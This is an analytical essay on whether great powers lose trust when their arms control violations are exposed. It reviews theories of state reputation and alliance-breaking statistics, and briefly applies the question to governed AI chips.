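# Reputational costs to great powers from exposed treaty violations

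## What an exposed violation is supposed to cost

An arms control agreement limits the weapons that its parties may build, test or deploy. The parties are usually rivals, so many agreements also provide for checks by satellite, inspection or exchange of data. People who design these checks tend to assume that a state will suffer if its cheating is exposed, in part because other governments will trust its promises less, even if none of them can punish it. How far this is true of great powers, the few states strong enough to withstand most punishment, matters a good deal for any future agreement among them, including agreements about AI chips.

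In January 1961, American officials debating a ban on nuclear tests focused mostly on how to detect violations. Fred Iklé's *After Detection—What?* (1961), published in *Foreign Affairs*, asked what would happen next. He argued that a government thinking of cheating cares about where it will stand at the end, and that even near-certain detection will not stop it if it expects to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb" the reaction. Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, had already worked through the problem in a RAND Corporation memorandum, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements: Deterrence vs. Detection* (1960).

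### Four consequences and Iklé's doubts

Iklé first considered world opinion. According to *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (2001), by the defence analyst Brad Roberts, Iklé doubted that public indignation could turn quickly into political or military changes that hurt the violator. He argued that "one reason world opinion is so impotent is that memory is so short." He also thought the public would have to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial, which is difficult when it comes from the accuser.

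Iklé thought economic and political sanctions were more useful, though mainly against cautious violators, since an adventurous government would mind them less. He worried more that the injured government would not keep them up. By the time it has proof, the evasion has already happened, and its other business with the violator looks more promising than a quarrel about the past. International organisations might strengthen its resolve, but the violator could also exploit their weaknesses. Iklé concluded that sanctions were unlikely to work without military measures behind them.

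Iklé split the military measures into two kinds. Restorative measures put the injured state back where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming its own testing after the other side has tested in secret. These measures give a violator nothing to lose. Iklé described the violator's view as "heads you lose, tails we're even", because it gains if the violation goes unnoticed and only returns to its original position if caught.

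A small model from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, makes the point exact. Lippitz and Strait (1989), in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections*, let *x* be the probability that the inspecting side responds if the other state evades, and *y* the probability that it leaves that state alone if the state complies. Evasion that nobody challenges is the best outcome for the inspected state, with a value of 1. A false accusation is the worst, with a value of 0. Accepted compliance (V3) and challenged evasion (V2) lie somewhere between. The state will comply only if

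*y*V3 > *x*V2 + (1 − *x*)

where the left side is the expected value of complying and the right side that of evading. Now suppose that the response only restores the old military balance, and that the state never cared much for the agreement, so that it likes the old balance just as well as compliance. Then V2 equals V3 and the inequality can never hold. A perfect inspector, with *x* and *y* both at 1, merely brings the two sides level, and any chance of escaping notice tips the choice towards cheating.

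However, a state that valued the agreement would lose something when it collapsed, so restoration would deter it a little. Iklé's objection therefore applies best to governments that signed reluctantly. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) suggests that these governments are also more likely to cheat, based on the cases of Weimar Germany, the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea.

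Punitive measures are meant to lower V2. The injured state takes the breach as evidence of the violator's intentions, gives up on negotiated restraint, and arms until the violator is worse off than if it had kept its word. Iklé expected this prospect to deter better than the others, but he doubted whether the injured state would follow through. That state would have to show in advance that it was ready for a "double sacrifice" of a larger defence budget and a greater risk of an arms race, and he expected doves at home to resist for fear of nuclear war.

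Changed beliefs thus appear twice in Iklé's scheme, as world opinion, which he dismissed, and as the trigger for rearmament. The belief that triggers rearmament is that the violator is dangerous, which is different from believing that it breaks its promises, though one breach may well produce both beliefs.

In 1983 the national security adviser, William Clark, put a version of Iklé's question to President Reagan in the memorandum *Soviet Violations of Arms Control Agreements: So What?* Roberts returned to the question in 2001 and reviewed nine ways the world had changed since Iklé wrote, several of which looked encouraging. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, whereas Iklé had been considering one proposed ban. Treaties had acquired standing bodies to hear complaints, and governments had more ways to impose sanctions jointly. But Roberts found few cases in which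 anyone had brought a violator back into compliance, except where the regime itself had changed, as in Russia. He concluded that the problem had hardly changed, even though its context had changed fundamentally.

One part of Roberts's analysis has aged badly. He took some comfort in the worst offenders by then being Iraq and North Korea, isolated states against which the major powers might act together. By 2018, Koch and colleagues listed Russia as a current offender for breaking the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. Most of the tools Roberts counted work only on small states, if at all.

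### Lost trust and its neighbours

A state's reputation for compliance is what other states believe, based on its past conduct, about how reliably it will keep its agreements. A reputational cost is what the state loses because others come to see it as less reliable. This cost is easy to confuse with other consequences of a breach. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman based his theory of compliance on reputation, reciprocity and retaliation, and for arms control linkage must be added.

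In an invented case, two great powers, Arland and Borland, each promise to keep no more than 100 mobile missile launchers. Borland's satellites then photograph 120 in Arland. Once Borland publishes the pictures, the violation counts as exposed, whether or not Arland admits it.

If Borland responds by building 20 extra launchers of its own, that is reciprocity, in which the injured party stops keeping the same agreement. If it bans Arland's steel, at some expense to its own carmakers, or fields a new weapon that no treaty covers, that is retaliation, a penalty that also harms the punisher. If it refuses to finish a half-negotiated submarine treaty until Arland scraps the extra launchers, that is linkage. Now suppose Corland, a third party with no stake in the launchers, is negotiating a gas pipeline with Arland. After seeing the photographs, Corland's ministers trust Arland's signature less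 and ask for a large deposit. This is a reputational cost to Arland, even though Corland did not set out to punish it.

For each historical case, Koch and colleagues asked which responses the injured states had considered or adopted. The possible responses they list include inaction, a revised agreement, diplomatic pressure, economic sanctions, a retaliatory breach of some other arms control limit, and military action. The list understandably leaves out lost trust, because it covers only responses that a government chooses, and Corland's ministers did not choose to believe Arland less.

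In real cases, linkage is hardest to distinguish from lost trust, because both can lead a state to refuse a new agreement. The stated reason for the refusal helps to tell them apart. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, which Koch and colleagues quote, the Trump administration argued against new agreements with a state in breach of several existing ones, saying that signing would indicate "a lack of consequences" for the breaches. That is an argument for linkage. If the administration had argued that Russia would probably break the new agreement too, it would have been describing a damaged reputation for compliance. The same administration's plan for a new nuclear-armed cruise missile at sea, partly a response to the Russian breach, was retaliation. Governments do not always give their real reasons, and a refusal may mix both motives.

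### Why great powers are the hard case

This matters because penalties don't work equally well on everybody. The final arbiter for the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons is the United Nations Security Council, where the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France each hold a veto and can block a penalty against themselves. Roberts noted that Russia and China had compliance problems when he wrote, and that the United States had spent more than two years in formal breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention because it had not passed the necessary laws.

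Penalties outside the Council are easier for a great power to absorb. Koch and colleagues judged that the threat of military action may have been the most effective inducement to comply in three of the four cases they studied. The exception was the Soviet Union, which built a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in breach of its 1972 treaty with the United States on missile defences. Military action over a radar was not a realistic threat against a superpower. Koch and colleagues conclude that the likelihood of detection did not deter Moscow, which assumed that it could tolerate the American response.

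So lost trust may be the only penalty left. Its advantage over sanctions is that it needs no coalition. Roberts observed that states rarely join in punishing a violation that does not endanger them; Middle Eastern governments took little interest in North Korea's breaches, and East Asian governments took little in Iraq's. Each could still have lowered its opinion of the violator privately, without giving anything up. But they may have been too indifferent to do even that, and this is mostly where believers in reputation and sceptics disagree.

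Lippitz and Strait assumed that evidence which brings no response is of little concern to the evader. Anyone who relies on reputation to deter cheating has to reject that assumption, and some invented numbers in their inequality show how large the reputational loss would have to be. Suppose accepted compliance is worth 0.6 to Arland, Borland catches nine evasions in ten, and there are no false accusations. If Borland responds by restoring the balance, so that Arland falls back to 0.6, a further loss of less than 0.05 through damaged trust is enough to make cheating worse than complying. If nobody responds and Arland keeps its gains, the loss has to exceed 0.44, which is more than everything Arland stood to gain by cheating. Even a small loss of trust can therefore add usefully to reciprocity, but it has to be very large to deter a great power on its own.

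### Governed chips

The same problem arises for AI chips, the specialised processors on which developers train and run large AI models. A governed chip is an AI chip whose location, use or features are subject to agreed rules and checks. The rules might confine it to a declared data centre or limit how many such chips may work together, and the checks might include seals, location reports and records of use. Tampering means altering the chip, its seals or its records so that the rules or checks no longer work. Replacing a broken seal with a forgery is tampering, while moving an untouched chip to a forbidden site breaks the rules in another way. A company or a single official could do either, so an accuser also has to show that a government was responsible, which is the problem of attribution. Whatever the AI talks between Washington and Beijing produce, great powers have no record yet of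 keeping or breaking rules like these, so the evidence has to come from older agreements about missiles, radars and biological weapons.

### What would count as a loss

A great power might lose trust among its allies, its other partners, or the states it negotiates with, and each loss would leave different evidence. Allies depend on one another for defence, so the strongest evidence would be an ally taking steps that put its own interests at risk, such as closing a base, starting a weapons programme as insurance, or siding with the accuser when it could have stayed silent. A week of disapproving statements with no change in behaviour would be weak evidence. Other partners are the states that trade or cooperate with the violator without an alliance. Like Corland, they might ask for deposits or shorter contracts, find a second supplier, or walk away. In negotiations, credibility is the weight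 the other side gives to a promise. Its loss should show up as demands for more intrusive inspection, smaller and more easily reversible steps, or a legislature voting down a treaty because it expects the other party to cheat.

For any of these to count, the change should come after exposure and be connected to the breach. That connection is hard to establish when the violator has also started a war. Roberts pointed out that Iraq and North Korea, the leading violators of his day, had also attacked their neighbours. When a state starts a war within a few years of breaking a treaty, the war gives its partners a stronger reason to leave than the breach does. Deterrence is also hard to study, because a government that keeps its word to protect its reputation leaves no violation to examine. Koch and colleagues concede that their cases, all violations, may be a skewed sample for judging deterrence.

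A new agreement does not prove that trust survived the violation of an earlier one. Roberts inferred from the 30 or so measures the United States joined after 1961 that cheating, much of it Soviet, had never seemed serious enough to stop presidents from negotiating. Yet he also found that arms controllers no longer readily believed that states keep their promises. Koch and colleagues would go further and replace Reagan's maxim "trust but verify" with "verify but still don't trust". A violator may therefore still get new treaties but have to accept more inspections because of its record.

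## What theories of reputation predict

A violator that still gets new treaties but has to accept more inspectors in return fits the most optimistic theory of reputation fairly well. The theory goes back to Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations, who asked in *After Hegemony* (1984) why self-interested governments follow common rules when nobody can force them to. His answer included fear of retaliation and the wish to protect a good reputation. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law*, Downs and Jones (2002) credit Keohane as one of the first to separate the two.

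### The optimistic case

Guzman developed this idea into a theory of international law, and Blandford's *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (2011) summarises the version he published in 2002. Punishing a breach also burdens the punisher, so every government would rather leave it to another, and many breaches go unpunished. States therefore pledge their reputations as a kind of collateral. A government that keeps its word can ask for more in the next negotiation because the other side values its promise more. If it breaches a treaty, potential partners value its promise less and offer smaller concessions or look elsewhere, so it reaches fewer agreements or has to concede more to get them.

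Some invented numbers show how this could deter a great power. Suppose Arland would gain 10 from the 20 extra launchers it has promised not to build, and the probability of exposure is 0.8. Its future agreements, with Borland and everybody else, are worth 100 to it, and exposure would cut the value of every agreement it affects by 20%. If it affects all of them, the expected loss is

0.8 × 0.2 × 100 = 16

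and cheating doesn't pay, even if Borland never retaliates. On this view a great power ought to be especially careful, because it has so many agreements to lose.

A breach lowers trust in a state only if it changes what other states expect of it. Guzman, in *Reputation and International Law* (2006), worked out when that should happen. Let *c* be what a state gives up by complying. Other states expect a state with a good reputation to comply whenever *c* is below some level X, and a state with a bad reputation to comply only when *c* is below a lower level Y. If a state with a good reputation breaks a promise when *c* is below X, other states are surprised and think less of it. If a state with a bad reputation keeps a promise when *c* is between Y and X, they think better of it. A state's reputation doesn't change when it does what everyone expected. For example, Iceland would gain no reputation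 by keeping a promise not to invade Lesotho, and a state in the middle of a civil war would lose none if it couldn't send out its environmental inspectors.

If other governments have long assumed that Arland cheats, or think that no state in its position could resist, Borland's photographs give them no new information and do no further damage to Arland's reputation. The damage may have happened earlier, when the suspicion first spread. A mild reaction to exposure could therefore mean either that reputation doesn't matter or that Arland had no reputation left to lose. Only evidence of what other states believed beforehand can settle which explanation is right.

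Guzman's 2002 article, as Blandford quotes it, also lists the factors that determine the size of the reputational loss: how severe the breach is, why the state committed it, how many other states know of it, and how clear the promise and the breach are. Exposure mainly affects how many states know. It may do little harm to the accused state's reputation if the treaty was vague or the state can offer an innocent explanation.

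Guzman added in *How International Law Works* (2008) that a violation does the most damage to a state's reputation in the area of the broken treaty, and less in more distant areas. Brewster (2009), in *The limits of reputation on compliance*, quotes his comparison with ripples on a lake. A state caught breaking a missile treaty would suffer most in missile talks, somewhat less in other arms control, and a little in trade. In this theory, the damage reaches other areas because a government willing to break one promise probably cares less about the future than others had thought, which would make it less reliable everywhere.

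Guzman did not offer his theory of reputation as an explanation of why great powers would keep arms control agreements. According to Blandford, he listed arms agreements in 2002 among the subjects that international law was unlikely to affect, because the stakes are too high for a modest loss of reputation to outweigh them. Thompson (2009), in *The rational enforcement of international law*, lists further limits that Guzman concedes in his 2008 book. Reputation has little influence on aggressive states that don't expect to need credible promises, or on pariah states with little reputation left to lose. A government may care more about its reputation for resolve, meaning its readiness to fight or stand firm, and may break a treaty to keep it. Uncertainty about the facts or the rules also weakens the effect. Guzman summarized the effect of reputation as "a thumb on the scale", which Thompson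 finds closer to the sceptics' view than Guzman intended.

Thompson would add punishment where reputation falls short. In his model, a powerful state punishes a violator when the breach hurts it more than imposing a penalty would, counting both its material losses and the political damage of acting without support. Other states are more willing to support it when the rule and the breach are clear. Exposure could therefore matter even if the violator lost no trust, because it would make a penalty easier to defend. Against a great power, though, the material losses are likely to be the larger obstacle, and clear evidence would not reduce them.

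### Separate reputations

Downs and Jones doubted the other half of the optimistic case, that each state has a single reputation which any breach will damage. If that were so, states should keep their treaties almost perfectly, because every breach would put all their agreements at risk. They should also keep all their treaties about equally well, but the same state often keeps some much better than others. When Downs and Jones wrote, the United States was paying its NATO bills while owing dues to the United Nations, and officials in each organisation judged it by its dealings with that organisation.

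They considered two defences of the idea that a state has a single reputation. The first is that reliability reflects a state's character, but if so, it should be similar across treaties, as a person's honesty is across dealings. The second is that governments strategically cultivate a general reputation. But a government that found it useful to be more reliable in trade than in environmental policy would soon have a separate reputation in each, because its partners would notice the difference and would be foolish to judge its promises on tariffs by its record on fishing.

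Downs and Jones begin their explanation of the differences with the cost of compliance, which rarely stays constant. They borrow from the lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, who traced most violations to vague treaty language, states' limited capacity to do what they had promised, and unforeseen social, economic or political changes. Each of these affects some agreements more than others. A mild recession may tempt a government to raise tariffs without making it more likely to break a pesticide treaty. Rules against trade in endangered species are much harder to enforce in the United States than in Switzerland, because the United States is larger and has more traffic across its borders.

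Whether a rise in costs leads to a breach depends on the surplus, which is the agreement's worth to the state minus the normal cost of compliance. Suppose one agreement leaves Arland a surplus of 2 and another a surplus of 20, and the same pressure raises the cost of both. An increase of 5 would break only the first agreement, while an increase of 25 would break both. Arland's partners in the lesser agreement should therefore worry if it breaks the more valuable one, but its partners in the more valuable agreement learn almost nothing if it breaks the lesser one.

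A breach therefore casts doubt on the violator's compliance with another agreement only if the burden of complying with both fluctuates for the same or similar reasons, and the violator values the second agreement no more than the one it broke. Corland, negotiating its gas pipeline with Arland, would have no reason to worry if the pressure behind the extra launchers was military and had nothing to do with gas. Borland, with a submarine treaty half negotiated, would have reason to worry because the same military pressure might lead Arland to build forbidden submarines, unless Arland valued the submarine treaty a good deal more than it had valued the launcher treaty.

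This changes the sum considerably. If only 30 of the 100 units of future agreements meet both conditions, the expected loss falls to

0.8 × 0.2 × 30 = 4.8

which is less than half of what Arland gains by cheating. Better satellites wouldn't help much. With exposure certain, the loss would still be only 6.

Guzman answered that separate reputations also concentrate the damage. Suppose the United States cares a great deal about future trade agreements and little about environmental ones. If only its conduct in trade affects its reputation in trade, each trade decision affects that reputation more than it would affect a general one. Guzman concluded that law should work better in the fields a state values and worse in the others. This is a good point, but for the loss on Arland's 30 units to reach 10, exposure would have to cut their value by about 42% instead of 20%. A cut of that size is conceivable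 for talks on the same kind of weapon, but it matters only if Arland still wants such talks, because a government that has lost interest in arms control has little to fear from a bad reputation in it.

Downs and Jones argue that states almost never agree to penalties as heavy as abandoning a treaty for ever after a single breach, and that they have reasons not to. One is that the threat isn't believable, because everyone can foresee that the violator could later point out that both sides are worse off without the treaty and offer to restore it. Another is that governments expect compliance to become harder for them now and then. They may therefore prefer a treaty with moderate penalties, under which everyone cheats occasionally, to one with penalties so heavy that nobody could ever risk breaking it. Their main example is trade, where many states didn't want strict enforcement because they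 knew they would sometimes need to protect an industry. It is less clear that rivals who limit weapons would be so forgiving, since an occasional breach could do them more harm than an occasional tariff.

One of the models Downs and Jones draw on is more worrying for arms control. The economist Joel Sobel studied games in which the value of cheating varies from round to round and the other player can't fully observe that value. A player can then build a good reputation while little is at stake and exploit it when the stakes are high. Downs and Jones's own argument doesn't depend on this result, but the result suggests that years of compliance with undemanding limits would be poor evidence of how a government would behave when it had much to gain from cheating.

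### Why this favours the powerful

Downs and Jones conclude that reputation protects powerful states the most, chiefly from being cheated. Most states value their relationship with a large power above their others, so a state that cheats the large power gives all its lesser partners reason to expect the same. A state that cheats a small partner alarms only those partners that think they matter no more to it than the victim did. A great power therefore loses little reputation by breaking its word to a small state, because its important partners need not conclude that it would cheat them too.

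Downs and Jones illustrate this with Haiti, where a small number of local security forces turned American troops away from Port-au-Prince. An American policymaker reportedly called it a blow to American credibility. Downs and Jones doubt that he rushed to call the German government to reassure it, since no German official would have thought Washington valued its commitments to Haiti and Germany equally. They deduce this from their model and give no evidence of what German officials thought, so the case illustrates the theory's prediction but doesn't test it.

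The effects of breaches between great powers are harder to predict. If Arland signed the launcher treaty reluctantly, as the states Iklé thought most likely to cheat did, its allies can assume that it values the alliance far more and need not worry. If everyone thought the treaty was central to Arland's security, the second condition protects hardly anybody. The first condition may not offer much protection either, because Downs and Jones suspect that serious security shocks also affect trade and human rights agreements. They expect reputation to improve compliance most in trade and security, and least in environmental protection and human rights. So under their theory, which sceptics often cite, the reputational damage from an important breach of an arms treaty could spread quite widely. How far it spreads depends on which shocks affect which agreements, and they admit that little is known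 about this.

The size of the victim matters less for treaties that provide a public good, a benefit that no party can be excluded from, such as a stable climate. A breach of such a treaty affects every party at once, and the important factor is how much the violator valued the treaty as a whole. A treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons comes close to providing a public good, but a bilateral limit on missiles doesn't, because each side can withhold its own restraint from the other.

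Downs and Jones also distinguish lost trust from linkage by where states cut back cooperation, which is a better test than the reasons governments give. States that expect another breach will cut back where it would hurt them most, while states that want to force the violator to change will cut back where losing cooperation hurts the violator most. The United States at times threatened to oppose China's entry into the World Trade Organization because of China's human rights record, but didn't threaten to keep it out of arms or environmental agreements. This looks like pressure, since a government that had stopped trusting China would presumably have been wary of its promises in those areas too.

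In the model, foreign ministries have to track a state's record treaty by treaty, estimate how much it values each one, and work out which pressures the treaties share. Downs and Jones concede that governments may not draw such fine distinctions. If officials use cruder rules, the damage to a state's reputation could spread further than the theory predicts, or affect agreements where the violation gives no good reason for distrust.

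### Governments with short lives

Brewster raised a different problem, which is that a state's reputation lasts indefinitely, while the government that decides whether to cheat may be gone in two years. That government gets the benefit of the breach now and leaves much of the damage to the state's reputation to its successors. An American president in his first year should care more about the country's reputation than one facing re-election. A dictator may care a great deal if he is secure and hardly at all if he faces a revolt. Parties last longer than leaders, but they also have to win the next election.

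Suppose exposure affects all of Arland's future agreements, as the optimists assume, but its government counts only half of the future. The loss that it considers is then

0.8 × 0.2 × 50 = 8

and cheating pays again, although the state as a whole still stands to lose 16. Combine the short-lived government with separate reputations, so that it counts half of 30 units, and the figure drops to 2.4.

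Phelan (2009), in *State Reputation as a Public Good*, extends this to politics within the state. An overall reputation for keeping agreements benefits everyone in the country, so no ministry or interest group has much reason to make sacrifices to maintain it. Phelan expects states to honour burdensome obligations for the sake of reputation only if someone at home gains from it directly, or if domestic politics can reliably make the various interests act together. In Arland, the army would get the launchers, while the trade ministry would face the suspicious pipeline negotiators.

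Changes of government also affect what outsiders conclude about a state. Brewster gives the example of the American detention of suspected terrorists at Guantanamo Bay, which many commentators thought had damaged the country's reputation. If foreign governments blamed the Bush administration, a new president with other views could repair the damage fairly quickly. If they blamed the voters, repair would take several elections. If they blamed the freedom that the constitution gives presidents in wartime, repair might take a constitutional change or a very long record of restraint. Brewster notes that in this last case the reputation does belong to the state, but it barely influences the president, who can neither improve it nor make it much worse.

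Guzman had anticipated part of this. According to Blandford, he wrote in 2002 that whether a new regime escapes the stigma of an old breach depends on the circumstances. Blandford adds a stronger reply for security matters, which is that in several of the states the West considered most threatening when he wrote, including Russia and China, the real decision-makers had changed little for a long time. Foreign observers also find it difficult to read another country's politics, so they seldom revise their opinion of it just because it has a new leader. If Brewster and Blandford are both right, damage should fade faster for a democracy that changes its policy along with its leaders than for an autocracy. However, a ruler who expects to stay in power has more reason to care about the damage, and so less reason to cheat.

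Brewster also rejects Guzman's view that the reputational damage from a breach spreads to other fields. A breach in one field may even make other governments more confident in another. If a Green party wins an election, it may break a trade agreement that restricts environmental rules but keep environmental treaties better than its predecessor did. The breach then reflects a change in policy rather than a general contempt for promises. The argument could also apply to military treaties. A government that builds forbidden missiles because it fears one neighbour may become more faithful to its allies, since it needs them more.

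Brewster's third objection is that distrust usually leads states to keep a violator out of the next agreement or demand more from it to join, which is self-defeating when the problem needs everyone's participation. Guzman thought that reputation would work well in treaties with many members, because all of them can distrust a violator without losing anything themselves. But shutting a polluter out of the next climate treaty does more harm than its breach of the last one, and the same is true of expelling a state from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Two great powers are in a similar position, because a state that refuses to sign another arms treaty with a cheat leaves the cheat's weapons unlimited. Demanding more inspection partly avoids the problem, if the violator still signs.

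The last objection, that the theory can explain both compliance and non-compliance, is the most serious for anyone who wants to use it. In 2002 the Bush administration raised steel tariffs in violation of world trade law. Brewster argues that Guzman's theory is consistent with a very large loss of reputation, if other states took the tariffs as a sign of disregard for all agreements, and equally consistent with a tiny one, if they drew conclusions only about politically sensitive goods. Brewster calls reputation used in this way an "error term", which scholars add afterwards to make the theory fit what happened.

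Guzman's earlier essay describes reputation as one influence among many, which works at the margin, so a breach by a state with a good reputation doesn't refute the theory. That is reasonable, but it means that almost no single case could refute it. More usefully, Guzman called the existing understanding of reputation "primitive" and asked for quantitative research. His thresholds lead to a testable prediction, which is that a breach should lower other states' trust if they didn't expect it, but not if they did. Researchers would need to measure those expectations before the breach, because it is too easy to claim afterwards that everyone expected it.

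### Breaches as signs of danger

Blandford thinks scholars have focused on the wrong losses by counting mainly what a violator loses in later treaties. A breach of an arms limit or a ban on the use of force also suggests that the violator is dangerous. Other states may respond by forming alliances against it, arming, or refusing informal help such as votes at the United Nations, military bases and permission to fly over their territory. In security, Blandford expects these losses to be much larger than the loss of future treaties.

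Blandford uses the idea of a focal point to explain why the legal breach matters beyond the weapons themselves. The economist Thomas Schelling applied the term to a clue that lets people coordinate because each expects the others to notice it too. A traffic light can work this way even when no police officer is present. States facing a rising power also struggle to coordinate, because each is unsure how dangerous that power is and reluctant to act alone. In 1907 the British diplomat Eyre Crowe wondered whether Germany wanted to dominate Europe or only to expand its trade, and looked for a line whose crossing would show which. Blandford argues that Crowe had no rule precise enough to serve as that line. A treaty that allows 100 launchers sets one in advance. When Arland builds 120, the breach draws attention to the launchers, suggests that Arland won't accept limits it had agreed to, and gives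 frightened neighbours a common reason to act.

The effect needn't be very large to deter Arland. With only 30 units of agreements affected, the expected reputational loss was 4.8. If exposure also led to alliances and new weapons that left Arland worse off by 6.5, the total expected loss would reach 10 and cancel the gain.

Blandford calls these costs reputational, but they come mostly from the belief that a state is dangerous, which Iklé had identified half a century earlier as a cause of rearmament. That belief is distinct from the belief that a state is unreliable. A state can seem dangerous even if it has always complied with its treaties, and a state can prove unreliable without frightening anyone if, for example, it secretly misreports how many obsolete shells it has destroyed.

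It is also hard to show that the breach itself causes the alarm. Blandford accepts that 120 launchers would alarm Borland under any treaty or none, and argues only that, other things being equal, an unlawful act alarms more than a lawful one. The comparison is fair in principle, but cases that differ only in legality are rare. Blandford tests his theory on the major conflicts and alliances of the past century and says it can be reconciled with the episodes that seem to contradict it, so Brewster's complaint about theories that fit everything applies here too.

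Blandford also relies on the political scientist Jonathan Mercer, whose *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) explained reputation through psychology. Mercer argued that an act creates a reputation only if observers attribute it to the actor's character. If they attribute it to the situation, they have no reason to expect the same behaviour when the situation changes. People tend to attribute behaviour they dislike to character and behaviour they like to circumstances, often ones their own policy has created. The same act can therefore give the actor a reputation with a rival but not with an ally.

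Borland, which dislikes the extra launchers, will conclude that Arland is the kind of state that cheats. An ally that feels safer because of the launchers will say that Borland's behaviour forced Arland to break the treaty, and will trust Arland as much as before. If Arland later scraps the launchers, Borland will attribute this to its own firmness rather than to Arland's honesty. This theory predicts that a bad reputation with rivals is easy to get and very hard to lose, and that exposure does the most damage among states that already trusted the violator least.

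Mercer's argument should be applied to treaties with some caution, because he wrote about resolve. Downs and Jones ask whether states will honour their agreements, which they point out is a different and broader question. They agree with Mercer that states have several reputations at once and that decision-makers pay attention to the particular situation, but they don't share his view that this is a problem for rational theories. Research on government debt by the political scientist Michael Tomz also supports a more rational account, in which lenders interpret a borrower's record in light of the circumstances. Blandford replies that investors have financial data and can spread their risks, whereas a state assessing a military threat has poorer information and can tolerate few mistakes. Blandford seems right about the stakes, but governments with large intelligence services may know more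 about a rival's launchers than lenders know about its budget.

### Rival predictions

The theories disagree about who should react to exposure, and that gives each of them a chance to fail.

| Theory | Who should trust or cooperate with the violator less | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Keohane and Guzman | All potential partners, and most of all those in the field of the breach | New agreements in that field on unchanged terms, after a breach that surprised people |
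| Downs and Jones | Partners whose agreements face the same pressures and matter no more to the violator | Lost trust in unrelated fields, or in relationships that the violator clearly values more |
| Brewster | Partners who expect the same policy to continue | Damage that outlasts a clear change of government and policy |
| Blandford | Rivals and neighbours, through new weapons and alliances | An equally strong reaction to a similar build-up that broke no rule |
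| Mercer | States that dislike the breach | Supporters of the violator who draw the same conclusion as its rivals |

Data on alliances can show whether states avoid partners that have broken their word, and survey experiments can test whether distrust carries over from one field to another. There are fewer cases involving great powers, and several theories often predict the same outcome. If Arland's allies stay calm after the photographs come out, Downs and Jones would say that the allies know how much Arland values them, while Mercer would say that they didn't mind the launchers. A breach that harms the allies would separate the two explanations. Suppose Borland responds by aiming new missiles at an ally's cities. Mercer's theory predicts that the ally will blame Arland's character and doubt its other promises. Downs and Jones's theory predicts that the ally, even if furious, will keep relying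 on the alliance as long as it believes that Arland values the alliance more than the broken treaty.

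## Statistical studies of states that broke commitments

Military alliances provide the best data on whether governments avoid partners that have broken their word. An alliance is a written promise, and researchers can usually see which state broke it and which states later allied with the violator. Much of this research uses the Alliance Treaty Obligations and Provisions (ATOP) dataset, which goes back to 1816.

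Violations in these data are often less dramatic than leaving an ally to fight alone. *International reputation and alliance portfolios* (Narang and LeVeck 2019) uses a list of 71 violations between 1919 and 1989, equal to 26% of the 272 alliances active in the period. The researchers who compiled the list blamed whichever state had plainly broken the terms. If none had, they blamed a state that had unilaterally declared the alliance over or cut diplomatic relations. If that didn't settle the matter, they followed the judgement of most experts. *Previous commitments & future promises* (Kimball and Alatassi 2009) counts 66 violated alliances in the period it studies, and only 15 of the violations happened during a war.

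### Whether violators find new allies

Earlier research on international crises found little effect of reputation. Such effects are hard to detect partly because states choose which crises to enter, so a state with a reputation for firmness may rarely be challenged. *The Costs of Reneging* (Gibler 2008) studied alliances instead, and attributed violations to individual leaders rather than states. It found that a leader's earlier violation made a new alliance less likely, and that alliance reputations also affected military disputes.

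In *Reliability, Reputation, and Alliance Formation*, Crescenzi, Kathman, Kleinberg and colleagues (2012) treated reputation as belonging to the state and gave old violations less weight over time. Using ATOP data from 1816 to 2000, they found that a reputation for upholding agreements significantly raised a state's chance of joining later alliances. This supports the optimists' main claim that potential partners look at a state's record. But the result is an average across states, so it doesn't show whether a bad reputation hurts a great power as much as a small one. Gibler controlled for pairs of major powers, but Kimball and Alatassi object that his theory leaves out how a state's power might change the effect of reputation.

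Kimball and Alatassi ran a simpler test on 60 states whose alliances had ended before 1950. Of the 18 states responsible for a violation, 17 formed another alliance after 1949, compared with only 31 of the 42 states with a clean record. Kimball and Alatassi took this as evidence against Gibler, but the comparison is crude. Each state had half a century to find one ally, so a breach could have made each new alliance less likely and still left almost every violator with an ally. The test also doesn't account for the possibility that states with clean records wanted fewer allies. It is still evidence against the idea that violators face lasting exclusion.

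Power probably explains part of the pattern. Kimball and Alatassi report that Brett Ashley Leeds, who studied wars and alliances between 1816 and 1944, found that major powers were more likely than other states to break their alliances. They often broke promises to minor powers, which tended to keep their own promises to major powers. Great powers are also attractive allies, so a list of violators will include many states that others want on their side regardless of past violations.

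Another problem is that the events that lead a state to break an alliance also change its need for new ones. Research by Leeds and Burcu Savun, summarised by Kimball and Alatassi, found that a change in a member's military power raised the risk of an opportunistic break by 152%, and an alliance with a new outside partner raised it by 128%. A state that drops an ally for a better one will look popular after the breach, while a state that drops an ally because it no longer fears anybody will look shunned, even if nobody distrusts it. These errors bias the results in opposite directions, and it is hard to say which is larger.

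### Hard times and easy times

Guzman predicted that a breach should damage a state's reputation only if it surprised people. LeVeck and Narang (2017) tested a similar idea in *How International Reputation Matters*. In hard times, when many states are abandoning their alliances, even a fairly reliable state may do so, and others learn little from its breach, whereas a breach stands out when almost every state is keeping its promises. They therefore predicted that potential allies would give less weight to violations in hard times, and found that states that had broken alliances in such times were more likely to form new ones than states that had done so in easier times.

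LeVeck and Narang gave each state an unreliability score, which rises more if the state breaks an alliance when few other states are doing so. Malta and Mali each broke one alliance, but according to the appendix to *How International Reputation Matters*, Malta's score for its violation in 1987 is 81 and Mali's for 1960 is 6. They used 4,794 yearly observations of states to estimate the chance that a state would gain an alliance in a given year. A simple count of past violations predicted this only weakly, and the relationship became statistically insignificant once they allowed for the time since the state's last new alliance. A higher unreliability score predicted fewer new alliances in every version of the main model. After a single violation, the chance of a new alliance fell at once and then recovered over about 15 years.

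This is the best statistical support for Guzman's thresholds, although LeVeck and Narang inferred what other states expected from how common violations were. No survey recorded what foreign ministries in the 1930s expected of Germany, for example. The scores also produce some odd rankings. Britain scored 68 for one violation, in 1975, while the Soviet Union scored 59 for five between 1938 and 1945. It is hard to believe that many governments thought Britain was less reliable.

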